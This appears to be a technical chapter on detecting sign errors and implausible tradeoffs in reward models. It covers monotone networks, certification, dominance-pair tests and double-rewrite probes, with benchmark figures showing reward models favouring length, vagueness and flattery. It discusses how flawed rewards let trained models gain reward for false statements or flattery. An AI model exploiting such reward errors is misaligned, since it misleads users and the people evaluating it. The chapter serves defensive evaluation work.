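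Rubrics come closer to what a reviewer needs because they fix the sign of each criterion. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), each prompt has a list of criteria with signed weights, positive for desirable properties and negative for violations. A judge scores a reply on each criterion, and a further step adjusts the scores for dependencies between criteria without changing whether any criterion counts for or against the reply. The judge's scores can still be wrong.

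### Monotone networks

A linear reward gives the tenth useful point the same value as the first, which is often unrealistic. Kitch and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. A monotonicity constraint allows such rules as long as improving a feature never lowers the reward. Kitch and Shah fit the most general reward that satisfies this constraint and use cross-validation to decide how far to shrink it towards a linear one. On hotel ratings, this reduced their proxy for estimation error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, though the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

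The oldest way to make a neural network monotone, dating from 1993, is to allow only non-negative weights. The team reverses the sign of the input for any attribute that should lower the score. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) uses a network of this kind to model how much a person values a bundle of items.

The method works badly with ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Such a reward model would have to give each additional useful point at least as much reward as the one before.

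*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) solves this by using three activation functions in each layer: the original, a mirrored version that levels off, and one that levels off at both ends. The user marks each input as rising, falling or unrestricted, and the network forces the signs of its first-layer weights to match. The paper proves that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that four layers of ordinary ReLU units are enough if all the weights are non-positive, since an even number of sign reversals cancels out.

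*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) builds on lookup tables instead. A table for two attributes stores a score for each of the four combinations of high and low values, and the network interpolates between them. The reward never falls as useful points increase if, for each value of the other attribute, the score with high useful points is at least as large as the score with low useful points. After each training step, the program moves any entries that break this rule to the nearest permitted values. A table with S inputs needs 2^S entries, more than a million for 20 inputs, so the network combines many small tables. It also includes layers that rescale or mix the inputs.

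Seungil You and colleagues tested deep lattice networks on a task of classifying what users want, with 19 of the 49 inputs constrained to be monotone. They trained on American data and tested on data from 20 other countries. The version that did best in validation scored 72.48% on the test, against 72.01% for an earlier lattice method with about half as many parameters. Every model in the comparison was monotone, so the result doesn't show how much the constraint itself helped.

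*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* achieves exact monotonicity by limiting how steep the network can be. If the score can't fall faster than an input rises, adding that input to the score guarantees that the total never falls as the input rises.

### Certifying a trained network

A softer method adds a penalty to the training loss wherever the slope has the wrong sign, without changing the network's structure. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) proposes such a penalty. Sartor and colleagues object that these penalties usually apply only at points in the dataset, so the slope may have the wrong sign elsewhere. Policy training can move behaviour into those regions, as it did with the spinning robot arm.

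Ordinary tests can miss such a region. Take a reward with u useful points and f false statements:

r = 0.4u − 1.2f + 1.5 × ReLU(u + f − 8)

When u + f is at most 7, adding a false statement lowers the reward by 1.2. Once u + f reaches 8, the last term takes effect, and each further false statement raises the reward by 0.3. A team that tested only short replies would always find the correct sign.

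*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) shows how to search every permitted input for a slope with the wrong sign. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the slope depends only on which units are on. Liu and colleagues give each unit a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and add constraints that exclude combinations no input can produce. A standard solver then finds the worst slope. In the example, it would find +0.3 and an input where this slope occurs. If the worst slope has the right sign, the network is certified. Otherwise, they multiply the penalty by ten, retrain and check again.

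Plots can also mislead. One network that predicted reoffending from criminal records looked monotone in plots that varied each of four features separately around one person's record. Changing several of these features together revealed a violation of monotonicity.

Certification took under four seconds for 100 units on a 48-core machine, but an exact search becomes impractical at around 1,000 units. The solver can stop early once it has ruled out slopes with the wrong sign. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues certify two layers at a time. This can reject a network that is monotone only as a whole, so they train every two-layer block to be monotone. On the criminal records, the certified network was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a deep lattice network and 67.3% for a network with non-negative weights.

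Runje and Shankaranarayana criticise this approach because it runs a solver repeatedly and relies on ReLU. Liu and colleagues describe an extension to smooth activation functions, but a language model with billions of weights is far larger than the networks they certified. The method is realistic for a small network that scores named attributes.

### Errors that satisfy the constraint

A constraint can hide the fault that made it necessary. In the earlier example with unrecorded useful points, a hard bound changes the weight on false statements from +0.4 to zero, so a language model trained on the reward gets no penalty for making things up. The team should treat a weight held at zero by the bound as a failed check and look for the missing attribute before using the reward.

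The error can also move to an unconstrained attribute. Suppose the team has no expectation about the sign of the weight on length, and the free fit sets that weight to zero. If each extra 100 words contain one more false statement on average, fixing the weight on false statements at zero moves its +0.4 to length, as +0.4 per 100 words. A 25-word falsehood then still raises the score by 0.1. Comparing all the weights in the free and restricted fits would reveal the shift.

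Correct signs also don't determine how much of one feature offsets another. The reward with weights of +0.6 and −0.05 satisfies both sign constraints. A nonlinear reward can be flat in places and still count as monotone. Deep lattice networks, for instance, clip inputs to a fixed range, so if the range ends at ten false statements, an eleventh does not lower the reward. Kitch and Shah also prove that when the sample is unbalanced, fitting a linear model to nonlinear preferences can reverse which criterion seems more important.

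A team can directly constrain how many useful points (u) offset one false statement (f). To keep that number between 2 and 6, it can give a monotone network the inputs u − 2f and u − 6f instead of u and f, so that the reward is non-decreasing in both. Adding one false statement and two useful points leaves the first input unchanged and lowers the second by 4, so the score can't rise. Adding one false statement and six useful points raises the first by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the score can't fall. The constraint also rules out sign errors, because raising u raises both inputs and raising f lowers both. The true reward fits this form, since 0.4u − 1.2f equals 0.3(u − 2f) + 0.1(u − 6f). The reward with the implausible tradeoff doesn't, because it would need a negative weight on u − 6f. The network's inputs must not be clipped within the range that matters, and the slopes must not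 both be zero, or the reward could still ignore false statements.

Some constraints rule out correct preferences. For example, an invented fact is usually harmless in a short story, so a team that penalizes invented facts can apply the constraint only to factual prompts, or define the attribute more narrowly as false statements presented as fact. A confident tone improves a true answer but makes a false one worse. A monotone reward can't represent this, because it lets one attribute change the size of another's effect but not its direction.

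The hardest objection for text is that the constraint requires attributes as inputs, while a neural reward model takes words. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem with chest X-rays, and used a network that processed the image without restriction but whose prediction could only rise with the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations. A text reward model could similarly process the reply without restriction and also take a count of false statements, which could only lower the reward.

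The guarantee would be weaker for text, however. Changing a patient's recorded age leaves the X-ray unchanged, but adding a false statement changes both the count of false statements and the text itself. The unrestricted part could then raise the score for the new sentence by more than the count lowers it. Scoring only the labelled attributes prevents this, but the score then leaves out everything the labels miss. The sign is guaranteed only for the labelled count, so a falsehood that the labeller overlooks still carries no penalty.

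### Monotonicity when comparisons are added

Papers on preference learning also use "monotonicity" to describe a fitting procedure in which adding a comparison that favours an item never lowers that item's score. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that this property can fail even when fitting a linear reward with two attributes.

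In their example, item a has attributes (1, 0), item b has (2, 0) and item c has (0, 1). Suppose the current weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the scores are 0.5 for a, 1.0 for b and 0.3 for c. A judge now prefers a to b. The reward gave that choice a probability of only 38%, so a training step of size 1 changes the first weight by

(1 − 0.38) × (1 − 2) = −0.62

The weight becomes −0.12. Item a now scores −0.12 and ranks above b, which scores −0.24, but a has also dropped below c, which was not in any of the comparisons.

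Fageot and colleagues worry that people who see this happen will withdraw their comparisons or report their preferences tactically. But the drop can be right. If the first attribute is the number of false statements, for example, the drop is right because the new comparison has corrected a sign error and item a contains a false statement.

The original Bradley-Terry model learns a separate score for each item. Adding a comparison that favours an item never lowers that item's score, but the model can't score items that no one has compared. Fageot and colleagues prove that some linear models can score such items and still never lower the favoured item's score. One of these models scores a video by adding a score for its channel to a score for the video itself.

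Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove a weaker guarantee that covers many nonlinear models. If a new comparison favours reply y over reply z, and has a small enough weight ε, refitting raises the score of y relative to z. For a Bradley-Terry loss, the lead of y over z grows by approximately

ε(1 − p) gᵀH⁻¹g

Here p is the probability the model already gave the judge's choice, g lists how the lead responds to each parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The result is positive if the model is at a strict minimum of the loss, with H positive definite, and g isn't zero. For a linear reward with a suitable regularisation term, the guarantee also holds for comparisons with full weight.

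The guarantee covers only the gap between the two replies' scores. Bareilles and colleagues find that a guarantee for each reply's own score would require conditions that language models are highly unlikely to meet. They also ran single training steps on six Llama models with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. These steps sometimes lowered the preferred reply's score and sometimes raised the rejected reply's score.

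A reward model can be monotone in its training comparisons and still contain a sign error. If a team fits a regularised linear reward to confounded comparisons, each new comparison shifts the reward gap between its two replies toward the preferred one, but the weight on false statements can remain at +0.4. A reviewer who reads that a reward model is monotone should therefore check whether the claim is about its attributes or its training comparisons.

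## Testing pairs in which one outcome is better in every respect

A reward model that reads text is not guaranteed to score false statements lower, but a team can test it on dominance pairs. In a dominance pair, one outcome is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one. The reward model passes if it scores the better outcome higher, and a tie counts as a failure. Nobody has to decide how many useful points make up for a false statement, so people who disagree about every such tradeoff can still agree on which outcome should score higher.

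Only two of the three replies in the running example, the sound one and the careless one, form a dominance pair. Both make three useful points, but the careless reply also contains two false statements. The reward with the sign error fails the test because it scores the sound reply 1.5 and the careless one 1.9. The reward with the implausible tradeoff passes, with scores of 1.8 and 1.7. The padded reply has the most useful points and the most false statements, so comparing it with either of the others involves a tradeoff.

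### What a pass establishes

Suppose a linear reward codes every attribute so that more is better, for example by counting false statements as negative numbers. It then passes every possible dominance pair if and only if all its weights are positive. The better outcome's reward minus the worse outcome's is the sum of each weight times an attribute difference that is zero or positive, so the result is positive when every weight is positive. If any weight is zero or negative, the reward fails on a pair that differs only in that attribute.

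Testing ten attributes takes only ten such pairs, and reading the weights would give the same answer. Scoring the pairs with the code that the training run will use is still worthwhile, because a bug like the one in the GPT-2 run would reverse every result.

Pairs that differ in several attributes can hide a sign error. If the better reply has a more useful points and b fewer false statements, the faulty reward scores it higher by 0.5a − 0.2b, so the reward fails only when b is at least 2.5 times a. If a and b each range from 0 to 3, there are 15 dominance pairs, and the faulty reward passes 11 of them.

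When the reward is nonlinear, each pair tests it only at the two outcomes compared. Any dominance pair can be split into steps that each improve one attribute, so a reward that passes every such step passes every pair. Covering every pair this way requires checking the steps from every possible outcome, about 78 million steps for ten attributes with five levels each. A team can prove the result region by region, as the certification methods in the previous section do for small networks, or test a sample of steps. If a pair that differs in five attributes fails, at least one of the five steps between the outcomes must also fail, and the team can find it by scoring the outcomes in between.

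### Failure rates in surveys

Researchers who run discrete choice experiments use dominance pairs to check their respondents. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) found such a test in 28 of 112 health studies published in 2015. In the 14 studies with available data, the share of respondents who chose the worse option ranged from 0% to 21%. It exceeded 10% in only one study, where neither option was actually dominant. *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease* (Hazlewood, Pokharel and colleagues, 2020) reported that none of 155 patients failed either of two dominance questions.

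A failure rate is hard to interpret unless we know how much better the dominant option was. Tervonen and colleagues therefore predict the rate by putting the fitted weights into the Bradley-Terry formula.

In the running example, a judge with exactly the true weights would fail 23% of pairs that differ by one false statement and 8% of those that differ by two. Observed failure rates were significantly below the prediction in seven of the 14 studies, above it in two and consistent with it in five. The same formula can be used to check the fit. If the predicted failure rate is close to 50% even for the best possible option against the worst, as in one study where it was 49%, the model has learned almost nothing from the comparisons.

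Wright, Vass and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences*, used this method in a survey of 1,000 people about newborn screening. The observed failure rate was 17.6%, below the predicted 30%, and they took this as a sign of good data.

That conclusion may be too generous, because people seem to find dominance pairs easier than the formula assumes. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the ease of comparing x with y depends on

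|U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |β_k(x_k − y_k)|

Here U is an option's total value and β_k is the weight on attribute k. The ratio is below 1 when advantages and disadvantages partly cancel. In a dominance pair nothing cancels, so the ratio is 1 however small the difference in value, and only a small fixed error rate remains. If that rate were 2%, a judge would choose the reply with one extra useful point 98% of the time, compared with 60% under the Bradley-Terry model. When problems were repeated in their experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on those with the most difficult tradeoffs than on those with the easiest.

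### Whether to drop people who fail

Nearly half of the 28 studies excluded participants at least partly for failing a dominance test. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*, for example, dropped 19.8% of its participants out of concern that their answers were invalid.

Tervonen and colleagues object that people who fail these tests may have lower health literacy or numeracy, so excluding them biases the sample and makes the results harder to generalize. The choice model also allows for random errors. Some failures are clearly mistakes: in *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, eight of 274 respondents chose a dominated option, and one of them picked the more expensive programme because it "costs less".

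Excluding people who fail the test also seems to change the results little. Ten of the 28 studies compared results with and without them, and none found the model sensitive to the exclusion. Wright and colleagues found the same, as did *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, where 9% of the 161 respondents failed.

A single dominance question is a poor filter because someone who chooses at random between two options passes half the time. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas compared such questions with the root likelihood test, which uses the probability of a respondent's choices under a fitted model. The likelihood test was considerably better in all but one scenario. A reward team can apply this test to each judge's full set of comparisons, but should review a judge's work before removing them, since removal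 changes whose preferences the reward represents.

### Testing the fitted model

A failure rate of 5% would be unremarkable among judges, whose attention sometimes lapses. But a reward model normally gives the same reply the same score every time, so a 5% failure rate means that the reward is wrong on one pair in twenty. A model can also fail when its training labels are correct. The feeding robot's labels contained no mistakes, yet its reward would fail on a pair with the spoon at the mouth in one outcome and behind the head in the other.

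A team should test the judges and the model on the same pairs and record the results separately. If the judges choose the better outcomes and the model doesn't, the problem is in the comparison data or the fit. If judges fail on scattered pairs, the likely cause is noise, which more comparisons will average out. If most judges choose the supposedly worse outcome in the same pair, the outcomes probably differ in some way the team didn't list. Tervonen and colleagues give the example of patients who take a higher price as a sign of better care.

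### Building the pairs

Ordinary comparison data may contain few dominance pairs. If the differences in useful points and false statements are normally distributed and uncorrelated, half of all comparisons are dominance pairs, but at a correlation of 0.95 only about 10% are. With ten uncorrelated attributes, the share is 0.2%. Survey designers often exclude these pairs because people's answers to them provide little information about tradeoffs, so most teams will have to build their own dominance pairs.

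The sheet of expected signs determines what counts as a dominance pair. An attribute with no expected sign, such as length in the earlier example, must be the same in both outcomes. The team should first change one attribute at a time, then several together. The pairs should include rare but severe outcomes, such as a fatal drug dose, and outcomes outside the range of the training data.

The table shows the better reply's score minus the worse reply's score for four pairs under three faulty rewards. Each reply is written as (useful points, false statements). Under the nonlinear reward from the previous section, false statements start to raise the score once the two counts total eight.

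| Better and worse reply | Reward with sign error | Reward with implausible tradeoff | Nonlinear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (3, 1) | −0.2 | +0.05 | +1.2 |
| (4, 0) and (3, 1) | +0.3 | +0.65 | +1.6 |
| (3, 0) and (3, 10) | −2.0 | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| (6, 4) and (6, 10) | −1.2 | +0.3 | −1.8 |

The nonlinear reward fails only the last pair, in which both replies are bad. Adding false statements to the short, sound reply would not reveal this failure until the reply contained 25 of them. A team should therefore also build test pairs by making bad replies worse, especially because policy training may produce long, flawed replies that the original language model seldom wrote.

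For text, the simplest method is to take a good reply and add an error or something harmful, or leave out something important. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers to general questions. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the error. Fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts passed these checks, so a team should draft far more pairs than it needs.

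*RewardBench 2* tests instruction following differently, by adding a requirement that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u, and pairing a reply that meets it with replies that don't. The researchers also checked by hand that meeting the requirement had not made the reply worse in other ways. Every dominance pair needs this second check. The team should ask annotators whether the supposedly worse reply has any advantage, and discard the pair if it does. Asking only which reply is better isn't enough, because a reply can be better overall and still worse in one respect.

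Edits can also make the two replies differ in style or length, and a reward model could then use those differences instead of the content. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) wrote harmful and sound replies in separate passes, because a language model that writes both at once may make them contrast in style. Omissions usually make the worse reply shorter, while added errors often make it longer, so a reward model that favours longer replies will pass the first kind of pair and fail the second. A test set needs both kinds. The next section explains how to correct for rewrites that change more than intended.

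### How much zero failures prove

If a reward model fails a share p of all the pairs a team might draw, the chance that it passes n independent pairs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no failures in 300 pairs, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1%. One failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a failure. By the same formula, the true failure rate in the Crohn's disease survey could be as high as 1.9% on each question.

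The bound holds only if the pairs are independent. If a team makes 30 edits to each of ten replies, and all the edits to a reply tend to pass or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to ten pairs, for which the bound is 26%. The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the team drew the pairs. If 60 of the 300 pairs are medical, the bound for medical questions is about 5%. A hand-picked list of severe cases isn't a sample from any such distribution, so a perfect score shows only that the reward is right on those cases.

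Even a true failure rate below 1% may matter a great deal, because training moves the language model towards whatever earns reward, including outputs that the reward model wrongly scores higher than better ones.

### Results for text reward models

Public benchmarks contain many pairs that come close to dominance, and current reward models often misrank them. One example in *RM-Bench* pairs a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat with a copy that replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct version 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same error.

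Liu, Yao and colleagues wrote every reply in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the correct reply. The first model had the highest average of the nearly 40 they tested. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the figures for the two newer models.

| Reward model | Correct reply more elaborate | Same style | Wrong reply more elaborate |
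|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The middle column is closest to a dominance test. The other two count as dominance tests only if the team considers length and formatting irrelevant, and if it does, all three figures should be about the same. The newest of these models has improved most where style favours the wrong reply, but it still prefers the wrong reply in 14% of pairs with matching styles.

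On *RewardBench 2*, where guessing scores 25% on most prompts, the top model in the 2025 table got 84.6% on factual questions, 98.4% on staying on topic and 66.3% on precise instructions. These figures can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs, because each failed prompt means that one, two or all three of the wrong replies outscored the correct one. The model therefore failed between 5% and 15% of pairs on factual questions, and between 11% and 34% on precise instructions.

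In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (first posted as *Misaligned by Reward*), Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested five leading reward models in depth. The models rated safe replies above unsafe ones in 84% to 92% of pairs, and actions that followed a social norm above actions that broke it in 88% to 95%.

Some models scored below chance on two sets of ethical questions, largely because the test was flawed. About half the pairs in one set joined unrelated texts, so neither text was clearly better. One 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39% to 99.6% when the pairs were properly matched and the prompt stated the task. A team that sees a surprising cluster of failures should reread the pairs before concluding that the reward model is at fault.

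Averages can also hide opposite errors. One of the five models, Skywork-8B, preferred the sentence that contradicted a stereotype in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral, but it did so in 60% of religion pairs and 36% of gender pairs. Evaluators should therefore report results for each attribute and type of prompt. They should also give the number of pairs, since the religion figure comes from only 78.

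### No information about exchange rates

Any linear reward whose weights have the right signs passes every dominance pair, whatever the relative sizes of those weights. The reward with weights of +0.6 and −0.05 passes as reliably as the true one. The CARLA driving reward described earlier would correctly score a safe drive above an equally long one that ended in a crash, but by no more than 0.00002 points.

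A good result on one attribute can come with a strange tradeoff. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes the most, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant, stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. The other four did so in 5% to 13%. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced InternLM2-7B's rate to about 13%, so the tradeoff depended heavily on the prompt.

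The score gap between the better and worse outcomes can give partial warning of an implausible tradeoff. *RewardBench 2* includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and gives credit when the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A team can similarly compare how much a false statement lowers the score with how much the score varies among equally good paraphrases. If paraphrasing moves the score by 0.3 and a false statement lowers it by 0.05, wording affects the reward more than truth does. This comparison can't determine whether a false statement should offset three useful points or six, so the team still needs the sheet of expected ranges for that.

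Dominance pairs can distort exchange rates if a team adds too many of them to the training data. Suppose judges err on 2% of dominance pairs regardless of the attribute, as Shubatt and Yang's model allows. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted only to pairs that differ by one useful point or one false statement would get weights of +3.9 per useful point and −3.9 per false statement. Both signs would be right, but one useful point would offset a false statement when it should take three. Learning the correct rate requires comparisons in which the more useful reply is less truthful.

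## Changing one attribute at a time

In a counterfactual probe, a team changes one attribute of a reply, holds the rest fixed and records how much the score changes. This change is the attribute's weight on that reply, so the team can check its sign and, unlike with dominance pairs, its exchange rate with other attributes.

A probe only requires changing a number if the reward model takes named attributes as inputs. For a model that scores text, someone has to write the changed reply, and it is hard to change one thing about a text without changing others.

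### Why average scores mislead

Instead of rewriting replies, a team could label existing ones and subtract the average score of those without an attribute from the average score of those with it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) warns that this difference includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the attribute.

In the earlier confounded data, where each false statement comes with four extra useful points, even the true reward gives a higher average score to replies with more false statements. A reviewer relying on these averages would mistake a correlation in the test set for a sign error and reject a sound reward. Confounding can also hide a real sign error. If the false statements in the test set are mostly in badly written replies, a reward that raises the score for false statements may appear to lower it.

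Reber and colleagues instead estimate the average treatment effect, a standard quantity in the statistics of cause and effect:

ATE = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

Here x is a prompt, Y(1) is a reply with the attribute, Y(0) is the same reply without it, R is the reward, and E is the average over prompts and replies. A dataset contains only one version of each reply, so someone has to produce the other.

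The ATT is the same average taken only over replies that already have the attribute, and the ATU is the average over those that lack it. For false statements, the ATT describes correcting a reply that contains one, while the ATU describes adding one to a sound reply. The two can differ substantially, so the ATU is the figure to check if the worry is that training will introduce falsehoods into sound replies.

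### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite each reply, with an instruction to change only the attribute being tested. GPT-4o also corrects typos and tidies the wording, which may affect the reward model's score. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the new version to restore the original attribute. RATE then compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original, because only the rewrites have been tidied.

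Suppose a reward model has the true weights from the running example but also deducts 1.5 for typos. The original reply is sound but full of typos.

| Version | Useful points | False statements | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | Yes | −0.3 |
| Rewritten to add a false statement | 3 | 1 | No | 0.0 |
| Rewritten again to remove it | 3 | 0 | No | 1.2 |

Subtracting the original's score from the first rewrite's gives 0.0 − (−0.3) = +0.3, so false statements seem to raise the score. If we subtract the second rewrite's score instead, we get the correct weight, 0.0 − 1.2 = −1.2.

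If the original had contained the false statement, a single rewrite would have given −2.7, because it would have removed the typos along with the falsehood. The two errors, +1.5 and −1.5, would cancel in a dataset where equal numbers of original replies had and lacked the false statement and typos were equally common in both groups, but few real datasets meet those conditions.

Write Re(y, 1) for reply y rewritten to have the attribute and Re(y, 0) for y rewritten to lack it. Leaving out the prompt, the effect for one reply is

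δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

Averaging δ over the replies with the attribute estimates the ATT, averaging over those without it estimates the ATU, and averaging over all replies estimates the ATE.

Reber and colleagues prove that these estimates are right on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute. Second, the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and another that depends on the accidental changes. The second part then has the same expected value in both rewrites, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it on average.

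### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested the method on attributes whose true effect they knew. In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score, and they added typos only to the reviews that did. As they misspelt more words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. One review scored −7.6 with typos and −5.6 after each rewrite. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.

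They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model, since the length of a review should hardly affect how positive it seems. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As they did this, the naive estimate of length's effect changed a lot and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

On leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long replies may be mainly an artefact of the naive method. They also tested a model built to remove such biases from an earlier one. They estimate that it improved less on length than the naive method implied, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

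The paper's appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers rewritten for length, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher in five cases, and the average difference is 0.002. In an answer about wrapping things in aluminium foil, the short original scores 0.079, the longer rewrite 0.095, and the rewrite shortened again 0.104. Length therefore appears to raise this answer's score if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but to lower it if the two rewrites are compared. GPT-4o also corrected "form" to "from" while rewriting. Eight answers are far too few to settle the dispute about length, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from the rewriter.

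The method is cheap. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

### When the unwanted edits don't cancel

A second rewrite removes only those side effects that don't depend on the direction of the change. In another of the published examples, GPT-4o made a description of a college degree negative by changing what graduates are "able to" do into what they are "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The first edit changed both sentiment and truth, and the second restored both, so the double rewrite attributes to sentiment any effect the falsehood had on the score.

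Adding or removing a false statement also changes the reply's length, so the estimate still includes any effect of length. The rewriter could instead falsify an existing statement. But if that statement was a useful point, the edit also removes the point, and under the true weights the score should fall by 1.6 instead of 1.2. Either edit is a valid probe as long as the team decides beforehand which change in score to expect.

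The assumption that the reward is a sum can also fail. If a reward model penalises falsehoods more heavily in polished prose, the double rewrite measures the penalty in GPT-4o's prose, which may differ from the penalty in the replies the reward model will score during training.

Sometimes the attribute doesn't apply to the text. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about clothes being "annoyingly the same size". It also tended to answer questions that it should have rewritten. Reading a sample of rewrites quickly exposes problems like these. A more formal check uses several test sets in which the attribute and a suspected side effect are correlated to different degrees. If the estimate changes from one set to the next, the side effect isn't cancelling out.

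### Effects that reverse with the context

Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 for refusing a dangerous request and deducts 1.5 for refusing a harmless one. If half the requests are dangerous and half are harmless, the average treatment effect of refusing is zero, even though the model responds strongly and correctly to both kinds. A model with both signs reversed would also average zero.

The remedy is again to specify groups of prompts in advance and average within each, here using the δ values for individual replies. Each group needs enough prompts to reveal an error like the earlier one, in which false statements raised the score by 0.2 on medical questions. If δ has a standard deviation of 1 and only 20 of 100 prompts are medical, the medical average has a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to reliably distinguish an effect of +0.2 from noise. Detecting that effect four times out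 of five takes about 200 medical prompts.

### Comparing reward models with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to test whether reward models and people react to an attribute in the same way. It covered five attributes common in machine-written text: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user (which the paper calls sycophancy) and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to 100 questions, with one reply in each pair having more of the attribute. The questions suited the attribute; for example, those for flattery expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were technical questions about language research, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

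Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 comparisons, scored the pairs. Three general language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged which reply was better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the human judges were the researchers.

Averaged over the five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference and at −0.12 with people's. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Because the correlations are averages, their opposite signs don't mean that all five attributes have sign errors. The table compares how often the reward models and the people preferred the reply with more of each attribute.

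| Attribute | Reward models | People | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Wrong direction |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Under half | Wrong direction |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Right direction, penalty too small |
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | No error by this standard |
| Flattery | Slightly below people | About 50% | No error by this standard |

Only length and vagueness look like sign errors. For jargon, the reward models lean the same way as people but far too weakly, which is closer to an implausible tradeoff. The language models acting as judges preferred the flattering reply in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

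The evidence on length is weaker than it looks in the table. With 100 questions, the reward models' 60.1% preference for longer replies has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true rate may be barely above 50%. People's preferences were also weak. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about one length pair in six, so some of the 39.4% disagreement must come from noise in the human majority.

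These percentages measure how often a reply wins, not by how much. A reward model could score the longer reply slightly higher in 60% of pairs and the shorter one much higher in the other 40%, which would make the average treatment effect of length negative. This could reconcile these results with the small length effects in *RATE*, although the two papers also tested different reward models. A team should compute both the win rate and the average effect.

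The rewrites used to test vagueness may have changed format as well. In the example pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific reply is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a list of items with headings. The same reward models chose the more structured reply in 89.5% of pairs, so list formatting may explain part of their apparent preference for vague replies.

The comparison data may partly explain the errors. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons where only one reply used jargon, that reply won 54.4% of the time, but people chose the jargon-heavy reply in only 20.9% of the controlled pairs. Confounding would produce this pattern if jargon tended to appear in replies that were better in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer the related explanation that people notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two replies.

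A model that matches these evenly split judges still fails if the team's sheet requires flattery to lower the score.

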